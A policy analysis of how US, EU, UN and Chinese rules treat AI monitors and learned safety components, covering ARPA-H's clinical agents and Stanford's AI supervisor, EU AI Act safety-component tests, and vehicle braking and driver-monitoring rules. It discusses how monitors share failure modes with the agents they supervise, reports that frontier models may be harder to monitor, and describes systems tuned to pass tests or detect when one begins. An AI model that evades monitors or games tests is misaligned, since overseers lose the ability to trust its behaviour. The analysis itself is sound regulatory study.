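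ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each develop a clinical agent, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will work on introducing the technology into health systems, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will evaluate it independently. The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years. Hughes (2026) notes in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* that the programme could create a regulatory pathway for later clinical AI.

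The clinical agents cannot use the exclusion for decision support because they deal directly with patients, and no earlier device has the same purpose. Atman therefore plans to submit a De Novo request, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). If the FDA grants it, the resulting device definition and special controls could shape later products, as earlier De Novo grants did for retinal tests and insulin controllers.

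Two of the teams already plan to have written rules control clinical decisions. Atman will use a large language model to talk to patients and interpret records, but a deterministic engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria will make the decisions and record the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Updoc will use its rules system as a monitor. The conversational part will propose actions, and the rules system, built by clinicians, will check each one against approved protocols and block any that fail before they take effect.

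Atman's chief executive, Rahul Patel, cited the need for regulatory approval as a reason for this choice. He said that nobody can let a language model act alone on reasoning that nobody can examine, and that "permission is the whole game here". Patel was promoting his company's product, and heart failure treatment would suit written rules anyway, because doctors raise doses in small steps and check blood tests and blood pressure along the way. His statement is still unusually direct evidence that a developer had reviewers in mind when it divided the roles.

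Stanford's supervisor reverses the usual arrangement, in which simple code checks a machine learning system that acts. It will work in three stages, each using more computing than the last. It will first pick out unusual cases, then screen them with written rules, and finally send some to an AI agent that researches the case and gives reasons for each finding. ARPA-H wants it to detect, in real time, unsafe recommendations and situations unlike those the clinical agent was built for. If the supervisor and a clinical agent rely on similar language models, they may share some mistakes, so the early stages matter for independence as well as for reducing computing.

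Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, considers the supervisor the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisor has to work for any disease so that hospitals can eventually use it with other agents. ARPA-H originally hoped the FDA would authorise both the clinical agents and the supervisor, but in September it announced that only the clinical teams must submit an application, within 24 months of their contracts, or around September 2028. The FDA has no established class for software whose purpose is to supervise another maker's clinical AI, and Stanford may have to help define one.

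## When European Union law treats a learned monitor as high-risk

A supervisor like Stanford's can count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, log its operation, allow for human oversight under Article 14, and show that it is accurate and secure. Some AI is high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, but a monitor in a physical product is more likely to become high-risk through product safety law.

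To count as high-risk by that route, an AI system must be a "safety component" of a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. The listed laws cover machinery, lifts, toys, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other products.

### Purpose and consequence

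A component qualifies as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

Most monitors meet the purpose test almost by definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give several examples of safety functions, including detecting situations that could lead to injury, detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, and triggering a safe stop. They also include supervising another system that performs a safety function, for instance when AI uses sensors to check in real time that a safety component is working.

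Automation, convenience and better performance are not safety functions in themselves, so an AI system that simply runs a machine efficiently can be a safety component only under the consequence test. For that test, the Commission counts missed hazards, false alarms, late outputs and gradual drift as failures. It requires the danger to be more than theoretical and defines endangerment as "an increase in hazard", as when AI puts a product into an unsafe state, keeps it there or blocks a protective response.

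Makers have more control over the purpose test, because they write the instructions, technical documents and advertising that establish what a product is for. They can't avoid the consequence test by changing their advertising, because its evidence comes from the system's design and an analysis of how it can fail.

The Act required the European Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released the draft for comment only on 19 May and appeared not to have published a final version by early December. Even final guidelines would not bind a court. The purpose test now has a firmer basis, however, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the draft's explanation of a safety function to the Act in July.

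### A robot camera, a boiler and a forklift

The European Commission gives the example of a camera with a neural network that detects people entering an industrial robot's cell and makes the robot stop or slow down. The camera meets the purpose test because its maker intends it to prevent injury. It would almost certainly meet the consequence test too, since workers enter the cell expecting the robot to stop. Whether it is high-risk depends on the separate condition about outside assessment, which for robots comes from machinery law.

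Another of the Commission's examples is AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance, such as a boiler, to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, so the optimiser fails the purpose test. But if the boiler's design means that a failure of the optimiser could start a fire, cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide, the optimiser meets the consequence test. Gas appliances need an outside examination before sale, so the optimiser would then be high-risk. AI that only schedules the heating would not be high-risk, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill.

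The boiler's maker has a reason to add a conventional monitor. If a simple, independent cut-off closes the gas valve whenever combustion becomes dangerous, the maker can argue that the optimiser's failure no longer endangers anyone. ISO 26262 similarly lets a car maker leave a planner ungraded if a fully graded checker monitors it. But the Commission doesn't work through such a case, and the Act has no integrity levels that specify how reliable the cut-off would have to be. A cut-off that used machine learning would itself be a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

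The hardest case is an optional warning system. Suppose a forklift already meets the safety rules with mirrors and a trained driver, and its maker offers a camera with machine learning software that beeps when someone is standing behind the forklift but cannot apply the brakes. If the system fails, the driver has the same mirrors and view as the driver of a forklift sold without it.

The forklift camera is a safety component under the purpose test. The consequence test is harder to apply because the answer depends on what the forklift is compared with. A forklift with a broken camera is more dangerous than one whose camera works, but it may be no more dangerous than one that never had a camera. The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard but does not specify which comparison to make. Its reference to AI that causes a product to "remain in an unsafe state" could fit a missed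 warning, but only if reversing without a warning is itself unsafe.

### What an added warning costs

The forklift example suggests that the Act penalises makers for adding learned monitors. A maker that sells the forklift without the camera has no duties under the Act, but one that adds the camera has a safety component, even if the camera's failure would only restore the original risk. An AI system that automates the forklift's paperwork would be equally harmless if it failed, but it is not a safety component because it has no protective purpose.

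The Act places a heavier burden on learned monitors than on simple ones. Its definition of AI includes some expert systems that reason from written rules, but excludes ordinary software that only carries out operations people fully specified. A maker could therefore avoid the Act by using an ultrasonic sensor that beeps whenever anything comes within two metres. In a warehouse, that sensor would sound at every shelf, and drivers would probably learn to ignore it.

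A good argument for regulating the camera anyway is that drivers will come to rely on it. Suppose a driver without a camera notices 90% of the people standing behind the forklift, a working camera detects 95%, and their errors are independent. If the driver keeps looking as carefully as before, together they miss 0.5% of people. If the driver relies on the beep and notices only half of the people, together they miss 2.5%, which is still much better than the 10% the driver missed without a camera. But if the camera then fails without the driver knowing, the driver misses 50%, five times as many as before the maker added it.

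Reliance can therefore turn a harmless failure into a dangerous one, even when the camera makes the forklift safer overall. If the camera is silently out of action for a share $f$ of the time, its benefit disappears when

$$0.025(1-f) + 0.5f = 0.10,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.16$. On these invented figures, the camera would have to be broken about a sixth of the time to do more harm than good. The consequence test doesn't weigh accidents prevented against accidents caused in this way. EASA's proposed allowance for "net safety benefit" would do so for aircraft.

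The reliance argument justifies some scrutiny of an added warning, especially of whether it tells the driver when it has stopped working. It is a weaker reason to apply every high-risk requirement to a device that is much better than nothing. Those requirements also have limited reach in practice, because a safety component is high-risk only if the product meets the condition about outside assessment. Forklifts are not on the machinery law's list of products that may need such assessment. A camera with a fixed network would therefore probably not be high-risk if the forklift's maker built it in, though it might be if it were sold separately as a protective device.

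### Self-evolving safety components

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the Machinery Regulation, the part must perform a safety function, its failure must endanger people, its maker must sell it independently, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Under the AI Act, either a protective purpose or a dangerous failure is enough. The Commission says that only the AI Act's definition matters when deciding whether AI is high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation determines which products need outside assessment.

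The Machinery Regulation has three procedures:

- **Part A of its Annex I:** an outside body must always take part. It can examine a representative design, assess the maker's whole quality system or check each unit.
- **Part B of the same annex:** the maker may assess the product itself, but only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognised) covering all the relevant requirements.
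- **Products not listed in the annex:** the maker assesses the product itself.

Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machinery with such systems built in, though the outside body needs to assess only those systems. A self-evolving network that stops a robot when someone enters its cell therefore needs outside assessment, but these entries do not require it for a network that plans the robot's ordinary work. This is close to the reverse of the car industry's decomposition rules, which ease approval most for a learned actor, though both approaches make a conventional monitor the easier choice.

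The Machinery Regulation requires that any self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on the software's safety decisions and keep it for a year. A maker of unlisted machinery checks these requirements itself.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much wider. It listed all software ensuring safety functions, "including AI systems", and machinery with built-in AI that ensured safety functions. Hand-written safety software would also have needed outside assessment, and makers of listed products could not have avoided it by following harmonised standards. The final text removed most of the burden on ordinary software but made learned safety functions a special category.

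The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and makers and lawyers dispute whether the term covers a network that engineers froze before sale. On the narrow reading, it does not, because a frozen network's behaviour no longer changes. The technical requirements fit this reading well. They refer to a machine's "learning phase" and require makers to prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules in dangerous ways, and a frozen network cannot change them at all.

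On the broad reading, a frozen network is still covered because its behaviour evolved through machine learning during training. This reading fits the reasons for outside assessment better. One ground for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and engineers still can't trace each behaviour of a frozen network to a requirement. The narrow reading is more natural, but a maker that relies on it takes a legal risk.

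The answer matters less for a robot camera that its maker sells separately. Part B covers protective devices that detect people, so even a frozen camera needs outside assessment unless harmonised standards cover it fully. Existing standards mostly suit devices such as light curtains and laser scanners, and a maker would struggle to show that they cover a neural network. If the robot's maker builds in its own frozen camera, Part B's entry for protective devices does not apply, and ordinary industrial robots are not listed. In that case, the answer determines whether the camera needs outside assessment and whether it is high-risk under the AI Act.

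A product in Part B can count as high-risk even if its maker follows harmonised standards and assesses it without an outside body. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that a maker's choice of procedure does not determine the risk category. In its briefing *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke calls this interpretation expansive and expects it to bring substantially more AI systems into the high-risk category. The July amendment supports the Commission's interpretation by clarifying that high-risk status does not remove a maker's option to rely on harmonised standards. That clarification would be unnecessary if products with the option were never high-risk.

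### The July 2026 amendment

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both tests for a safety component but narrowed them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The boiler optimiser therefore still qualifies.

The exception does not mention property, although the main definition still does. An optimiser that could destroy an expensive machine but could not hurt anyone would meet the definition's consequence test, but the new exclusion appears to remove it, and the exception does not restore it. A court might read the provisions differently, because the amendment's preamble refers to risks to people or property.

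The European Union also delayed the requirements, partly because standards were missing. The requirements will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to AI on the list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

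A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements take effect can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could discourage makers from improving older monitors. A company that retrains a pedestrian detector to recognise people in wheelchairs might have to bring the whole system into compliance, while a competitor that leaves its older detector unchanged would not.

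The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products but are applied to Section B products through each sector's own law. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's tests still determine which machinery AI is high-risk, so the move affects which law sets out the maker's duties more than which monitors those duties cover.

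Machine builders wanted this change. Trade associations such as Germany's VDMA argued that companies should not have to apply two overlapping laws to one machine. Trade unions, including the European Trade Union Confederation, criticised the wider package as deregulation that could weaken protection for workers. For machinery, the amendment requires protection "consistent" with the AI Act, so workers may lose little if the Commission carries the Act's requirements over faithfully. But the deadline for the added requirements falls more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

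### Medical devices, cars and aircraft

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act will apply to them alongside the Medical Device Regulation.

| Product | Section | How the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, gas appliances, lifts, toys | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | B | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | B | Through future rules for each sector |

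Medical software sold as a product in its own right is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as most diagnostic and monitoring software does under Rule 11. It doesn't have to meet the purpose or consequence test. A learned sepsis alarm and an autonomous retinal test would therefore both be high-risk, although one monitors and the other acts. The purpose and consequence tests matter for AI built into a device, such as a learned dose check inside an insulin pump.

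The overlap with medical law may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where makers of Section A products can skip parts of the AI Act because sector law already gives equal or better protection. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but the July amendment did not move them. The Commission has separately proposed putting some medical software into lower classes. If that software no longer needed a notified body, it could leave the high-risk category.

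The European Commission gives lane assistance in cars as an example of AI that can be a safety component because of its consequences. A maker may sell it as a convenience, but it could cause a collision by steering unexpectedly. Automatic emergency braking would meet the purpose test. Neither classification makes the AI Act's main requirements apply directly to the car maker. The EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, and can adapt them to type approval. The Machinery Regulation also excludes cars and most aircraft equipment.

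Aviation works similarly, through Article 108 of the AI Act and the rules EASA proposed in 2025. The amendment fills gaps in the original list by adding seven more articles of the main aviation regulation. Rules made under those articles must also take the high-risk requirements into account. The amendment does not change EASA's limits on learned components.

### Monitors for general-purpose agents

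A company might use a language model to watch a general-purpose AI agent as it writes code or books travel, and block dangerous actions. This monitor is not high-risk under these tests, however much harm it could prevent. It may fit the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which includes a component of an AI system as well as a component of a product, but meeting the definition does not by itself make a system high-risk. The product route also requires a link to a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive.

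Whether a monitor is high-risk depends on where it is used. If the agent treats patients and its monitor is also a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, the monitor is high-risk. A monitor could also qualify under the list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, but not components used solely for cybersecurity. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines also cover linked AI agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. None of these provisions covers a monitor over an ordinary office agent.

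The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may still affect such monitors indirectly. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and monitoring can be one way to do this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

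## Vehicle rules that test results instead of code

Under the EU's AI Act, a maker's duties depend partly on whether a component uses AI. Many vehicle rules don't make this distinction, because regulators rely on track tests of the finished car. The car passes if it brakes in time and fails if it brakes late, whether a neural network or a carefully documented program controls the brakes.

These rules can also lead carmakers to use machine learning when the required result depends on perception. No regulator requires a neural network, but a car that must stop for a pedestrian at night will usually need one to interpret the camera images. Lidar could reduce that need, as it does in the Munich research vehicle, but most cars on sale don't have it.

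### Braking tests in the United States

NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, covers cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded. The agency explained its reasons in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), where it said that its main concern was the safety outcome and not the route a maker takes to it. The car has to warn the driver and then brake without touching the target. These are the tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

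| Target | Speed of the tested car (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car that brakes 12–40 metres ahead | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
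| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 | Day and dark |

In tests where "the driver also brakes", the tester presses the pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, and the system has to supply the rest of the braking. The system must also work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but NHTSA does not measure the result above the speeds in the table.

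The pedestrian tests require prediction as well as detection. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a steady rate $a$ stops within $v^2/2a$. Without braking, it would cover that distance in $v/2a$ seconds, so it has to start braking at least

$$t = \frac{v}{2a}$$

before the expected impact. At 60 km/h, with hard braking of 9 metres per second squared, that is 0.93 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 1.3 metres in that time. In the night test the pedestrian is heading for the middle of the bonnet, and a car 1.8 metres wide extends only 0.9 metres to either side of its middle. The car therefore has to brake while the pedestrian is still about 40 centimetres outside its path. Someone who is about to stop at the kerb could look much the same at that moment.

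Car makers objected to the no-contact requirement for this reason, telling NHTSA that it would force systems to brake earlier and cause more false alarms. Honda gave the example of a car parked on the right where the road curves left, which can look like an obstacle straight ahead. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect the curve. That answer is good for parked cars but weaker for pedestrians, because better perception cannot show what a person will do in the next second.

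The US rule has only two tests for false alarms, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. Such plates can confuse some sensors. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car passes if the system adds less than 0.25 g of braking. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted no unnecessary braking, but NHTSA considered small amounts hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

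NHTSA tests for missed hazards at a wide range of speeds but for false alarms at only one, so a maker that tuned its system only to these tests would probably make it brake too readily. The agency calls the false-alarm tests a baseline and expects makers to do much more. Excessive false braking can count as a safety defect even in a car that passes both tests.

The car must also check its braking system for malfunctions, including a sensor blocked by dirt, and show a warning light when it finds one. This helps keep drivers from relying on a monitor that has stopped working. But the light would probably stay off if the network failed to recognise a person, since that is not a malfunction.

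### A deadline that may move to 2031

FMVSS 127 applies to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying it until 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of 2030. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests of 2025 models showed systems still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking, so it may reopen the dispute with manufacturers.

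A trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had already challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Safety groups oppose delaying the rule. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "unnecessary" and found it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

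In 2024, NHTSA had limited evidence that makers could meet the standard. It tested six vehicles from the 2023 model year, and one avoided the car ahead at least once in every required condition. At least one met all the pedestrian requirements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had rated 194 pedestrian systems in daytime tests, and 33 of them avoided the mannequin every time. At night, 12 of 114 did. NHTSA argued that the others had performed worse because their makers had designed them for easier tests.

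Manufacturers began putting automatic braking into American cars before the mandate. Twenty of them promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Their pledge covered only low-speed braking for vehicles ahead, while the mandate also covers higher speeds and pedestrians in the dark, where perception is hardest. NHTSA expected every vehicle to need new software but only 5% to need an extra radar, so manufacturers would mostly comply by improving their algorithms.

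### Braking and driver warnings in Europe

The UN's equivalent, Regulation No. 152 (R152), is an "if-fitted" regulation, according to the copy on the industry site MarkLines. It sets requirements for automatic braking systems in cars and vans, but each country decides whether to make the systems compulsory. The EU has done so in stages. Every new car has needed automatic braking for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

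R152 is less demanding than the American rule, FMVSS 127. Its tests go up to 60 km/h. A car has to avoid a stationary vehicle completely from about 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. Carmakers asked NHTSA to adopt these limits, and the agency refused because it thought allowing contact would reduce safety. However, R152 includes a cyclist test, which FMVSS 127 lacks. That test took effect in September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

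For European approval, R152 also requires makers to explain the safety concept behind the electronic controls to the technical service that tests the car. Makers must also address false braking in situations such as bends and turns. Under the UN text, false alarms should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. The problem persists, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a 2025 French proposal for further work on false activation among several proposed amendments.

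The EU requires cars to monitor their drivers as well as the road. Drowsiness warnings have been compulsory on all new cars since July 2024, and distraction warnings since July 2026. In both cases the software only monitors and warns, leaving any action to the driver.

A drowsiness system can work without a camera, for example by recognising the small, late steering corrections that tired drivers make. The maker tests it on volunteers who rate their own sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale. The system should warn at level 8, where a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. It needs an average sensitivity above 40%, so an approved system can miss more than half of the cases. That would be a poor result for a braking system, but without the drowsiness system the driver would get no warning.

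Distraction warning systems must warn a driver who looks down, for instance at a phone in their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or 6 seconds at lower speeds. In practice, detecting where the driver is looking requires a camera and usually a learned model. The time limits are easy to program, but a method for determining gaze direction through sunglasses or in flickering light is much harder to specify. The mandate therefore leads makers to machine learning, although it does not mention it.

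EU law also requires these systems to process data inside the car and delete it immediately afterwards. That protects drivers from surveillance, but makes it harder for a maker to find out which faces or glasses cause errors and to retrain its network.

### Self-certification and type approval

American makers certify their own vehicles by attaching a label to each one. They can rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of running NHTSA's tests first. But the law forbids them from certifying a vehicle if, with reasonable care, they would have reason to know that it does not comply. If NHTSA buys the car and it fails its tests, the maker has to recall it and may have to show that it took reasonable care.

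US law favours tests of results because federal standards must be practicable and "stated in objective terms". A measured gap between a car and a mannequin is more objective than an assessor's opinion of a training process. NHTSA nevertheless considered asking makers for records showing that they had followed process standards such as ISO 26262 to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this, but the car maker FCA replied that NHTSA needs to understand only whether a product performs, not how its maker developed it.

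NHTSA kept the track tests and dropped the paperwork requirement, though it disagreed that such records were useless. It can still demand them when it doubts a maker's certification or investigates a defect. American vehicle regulators therefore see evidence of how a system was developed mostly after something has gone wrong, whereas aviation authorities ask for it before the first passenger flight.

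No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so a company can sell a car driven by a neural network without federal approval of the network, as long as the car has ordinary controls and meets the standards for brakes, lights and so on. Some states add their own checks, and California requires permits for driverless cars. Companies that want to remove the steering wheel and pedals face more federal obstacles, because many standards assume a human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard to distinguish vehicles with manual controls from those without.

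Under EU type approval, the national authority needs rules to approve a new model against. A maker whose technology does not fit the existing rules can apply for an exemption by showing that the technology is at least as safe. Type approval lets regulators examine a learned driving system before the public encounters it, but a useful system can wait years for rules.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

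On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light vehicles. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so it can take effect around January 2027 at the earliest.

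The regulation takes a different approach from the braking rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the work told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass or fail tests than on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service. This is probably because eight kinds of test can cover much of what an emergency brake has to do, but no manageable list covers everything a driverless car may meet.

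A safety management system is the maker's organisation for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors check it (UN News, 2026). The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular driving system is safe enough. The January draft required the driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

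To show, for example, that its car deals safely with pedestrians at junctions, a maker would first describe the junctions, weather and light in which the car may operate, and what a careful driver would do there. It could then simulate thousands of crossings, including rare ones such as a child chasing a ball. The regulation requires the maker to show that its simulator is credible, which it could do by repeating some of the crossings on a track and comparing the results. The maker would also test the car on public roads to check whether it had left out any common situations. After approval, it would have to report dangerous occurrences, which could show that part of its safety argument was wrong.

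A learned component can pass, but the maker has to produce far more evidence about its processes than it would for an emergency brake. Approval authorities also have to decide what a competent and careful driver would have done, and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global version avoids explicit performance metrics. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same network, yet countries that apply the regulation generally have to accept each other's approvals.

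The regulation seems to let makers choose between a single learned driver and a learned driver with a separate monitor. The draft guidance topics listed by GlobalAutoRegs include behaviour in critical situations and after failures, simulation, and reporting, but there is no separate topic for machine learning or independent monitors. A monitor could still make approval easier by strengthening the safety case, but makers would not get the fixed credit they get from splitting grades under ISO 26262.

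The UN prepared a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that do not use UN type approval. Each country must put it into effect through its own lawmaking. That could be difficult for NHTSA, because an overall judgment of a safety case fits poorly with a law that requires objective standards.

### China's draft rules for assisted driving

China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for assisted driving in September 2025 and planned to apply it to new models from 2027. The draft combines track tests, drives on public roads and checks of the maker's documents. It also requires the car to detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, and to warn the driver if not.

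The Chinese draft therefore requires a driver monitor in any car that offers this kind of assistance. It monitors a driver whose job is to supervise the software that is driving, whereas the EU's distraction warning is for someone driving the car themselves. Both mandates favour learned components because they depend on reading the driver's gaze.

### What a test track misses

NHTSA runs its braking tests on a dry, straight, nearly level road, with a clean windscreen, no rain or fog, and no bridges or signs overhead. The car never drives towards a low sun, and nothing but the targets stands within 7.4 metres of its path. Good performance under these conditions is necessary, but it is weak evidence of how the car will perform on a wet street full of reflections. This limit matters more for learned components, because a hand-coded braking rule that works on one clear day will work on the next,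 while a network may depend on some detail of the scene that nobody noticed.

Makers also build systems "to meet whatever thresholds are set", according to NHTSA, and a group of suppliers warned that a maker could program a car to pass any specific false-alarm test. With machine learning, a system could become tuned to the test without any intent to cheat. The regulations describe the standard mannequins in detail, so engineers will naturally include images of them in the training data, and a network may end up recognising mannequins better than people.

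The American rule partly protects against this. NHTSA can choose any speed within each range, so a maker cannot prepare for just one. Testers may also drive the car anywhere, at any speed and for as long as they like before the final approach, which makes it harder for software to detect that a test has begun. The false-alarm tests have less protection because their speed and layout are fixed.

Another weakness is the small number of runs. If a system avoids the target with probability $p$ each time, it passes $n$ runs in a row with probability $p^n$. A system that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 48% chance of passing seven. NHTSA expects a car to pass every run, however many the agency chooses to do. This is much stricter than its consumer rating programme at the time, which required only five successes out of seven, a standard the same system would have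 met 97% of the time. Yet even seven successes out of seven would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about 35% of the time. Track tests can expose a bad system, but the maker has to do far more testing of its own to show that a good one is reliable enough.

A software update can also replace the network that passed the tests. In Europe, UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an approved process for managing updates and to check whether each one affects anything the authority approved. If an update does, the carmaker must get the approval extended before releasing it. China requires carmakers to report updates to the authorities and to get permission for those that add automated driving.

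In the United States, a maker may not knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires, so it cannot release an update that it knows would make the brakes fail the test. But no authority has to approve the new version or test it again. A retrained network could recognise cyclists better and children slightly worse, and NHTSA might learn of it only from complaints or crashes. Even then, the cause could be hard to establish. NHTSA considered requiring cars to record what happened whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, but left the requirement out. Volkswagen had objected that investigators would usually need the camera images to judge whether the braking was justified, and that most current cars cannot store them.

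## Rules that make a person the monitor

Regulators can also accept a learned component by making a person responsible for catching its mistakes. This person may be the driver of a car that steers itself, a doctor reading an AI's advice, or the human overseer that the EU's AI Act requires. The arrangement resembles ISO 26262's split between an ungraded planner and a fully graded checker, except that a person has no integrity level and the rules require little evidence that the person can do the job.

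Under ISO 26262, car makers estimate what share of drivers could avert the harm from a hazard. The hazard's controllability score is C1 if at least 99% could, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. A score of C1 instead of C3 can lower the hazard's grade by two levels, so it matters a lot whether drivers will really step in.

### What assisted cars ask of the driver

The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises. The driver remains responsible throughout. The car must show whether the system is active, what manoeuvre it is making, and whether it has failed or is reaching its limits. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and to override it by braking harder than it does or by turning the wheel. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force,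 roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

The car also has to monitor the driver. Above 10 km/h, these are the latest points at which it must respond to a driver who looks away and does not look back. The distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | Distance travelled | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 180 m | Ask the driver to look at the road |
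| 8 seconds | 290 m | Give a stronger warning |
| 13 seconds | 470 m | Tell the driver to take control |
| 18 seconds | 650 m | Start bringing itself to a safe stop |

Makers can set shorter limits, and the EU's separate distraction rule lets a driver look down for only 3.5 seconds. Still, a car that meets these limits can travel a long way with nobody watching the road. To partly offset this, the regulation requires automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not suppress.

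UNECE, the UN body behind the regulation, expects that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also acknowledges that the monitoring detects physical signs, such as where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. Makers have to explain the system's limits in plain language, but no authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the explanation.

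The original text also required a warning once the driver's hands had been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the driver was watching the road. The UN has since moved towards monitoring only the driver's eyes. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), 2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed hands-off driving on motorways and let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC, a campaign group that opposed the change, argues that people supervise machines badly and that looking at the road does not prove that a driver is ready to act.

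### Watching without acting

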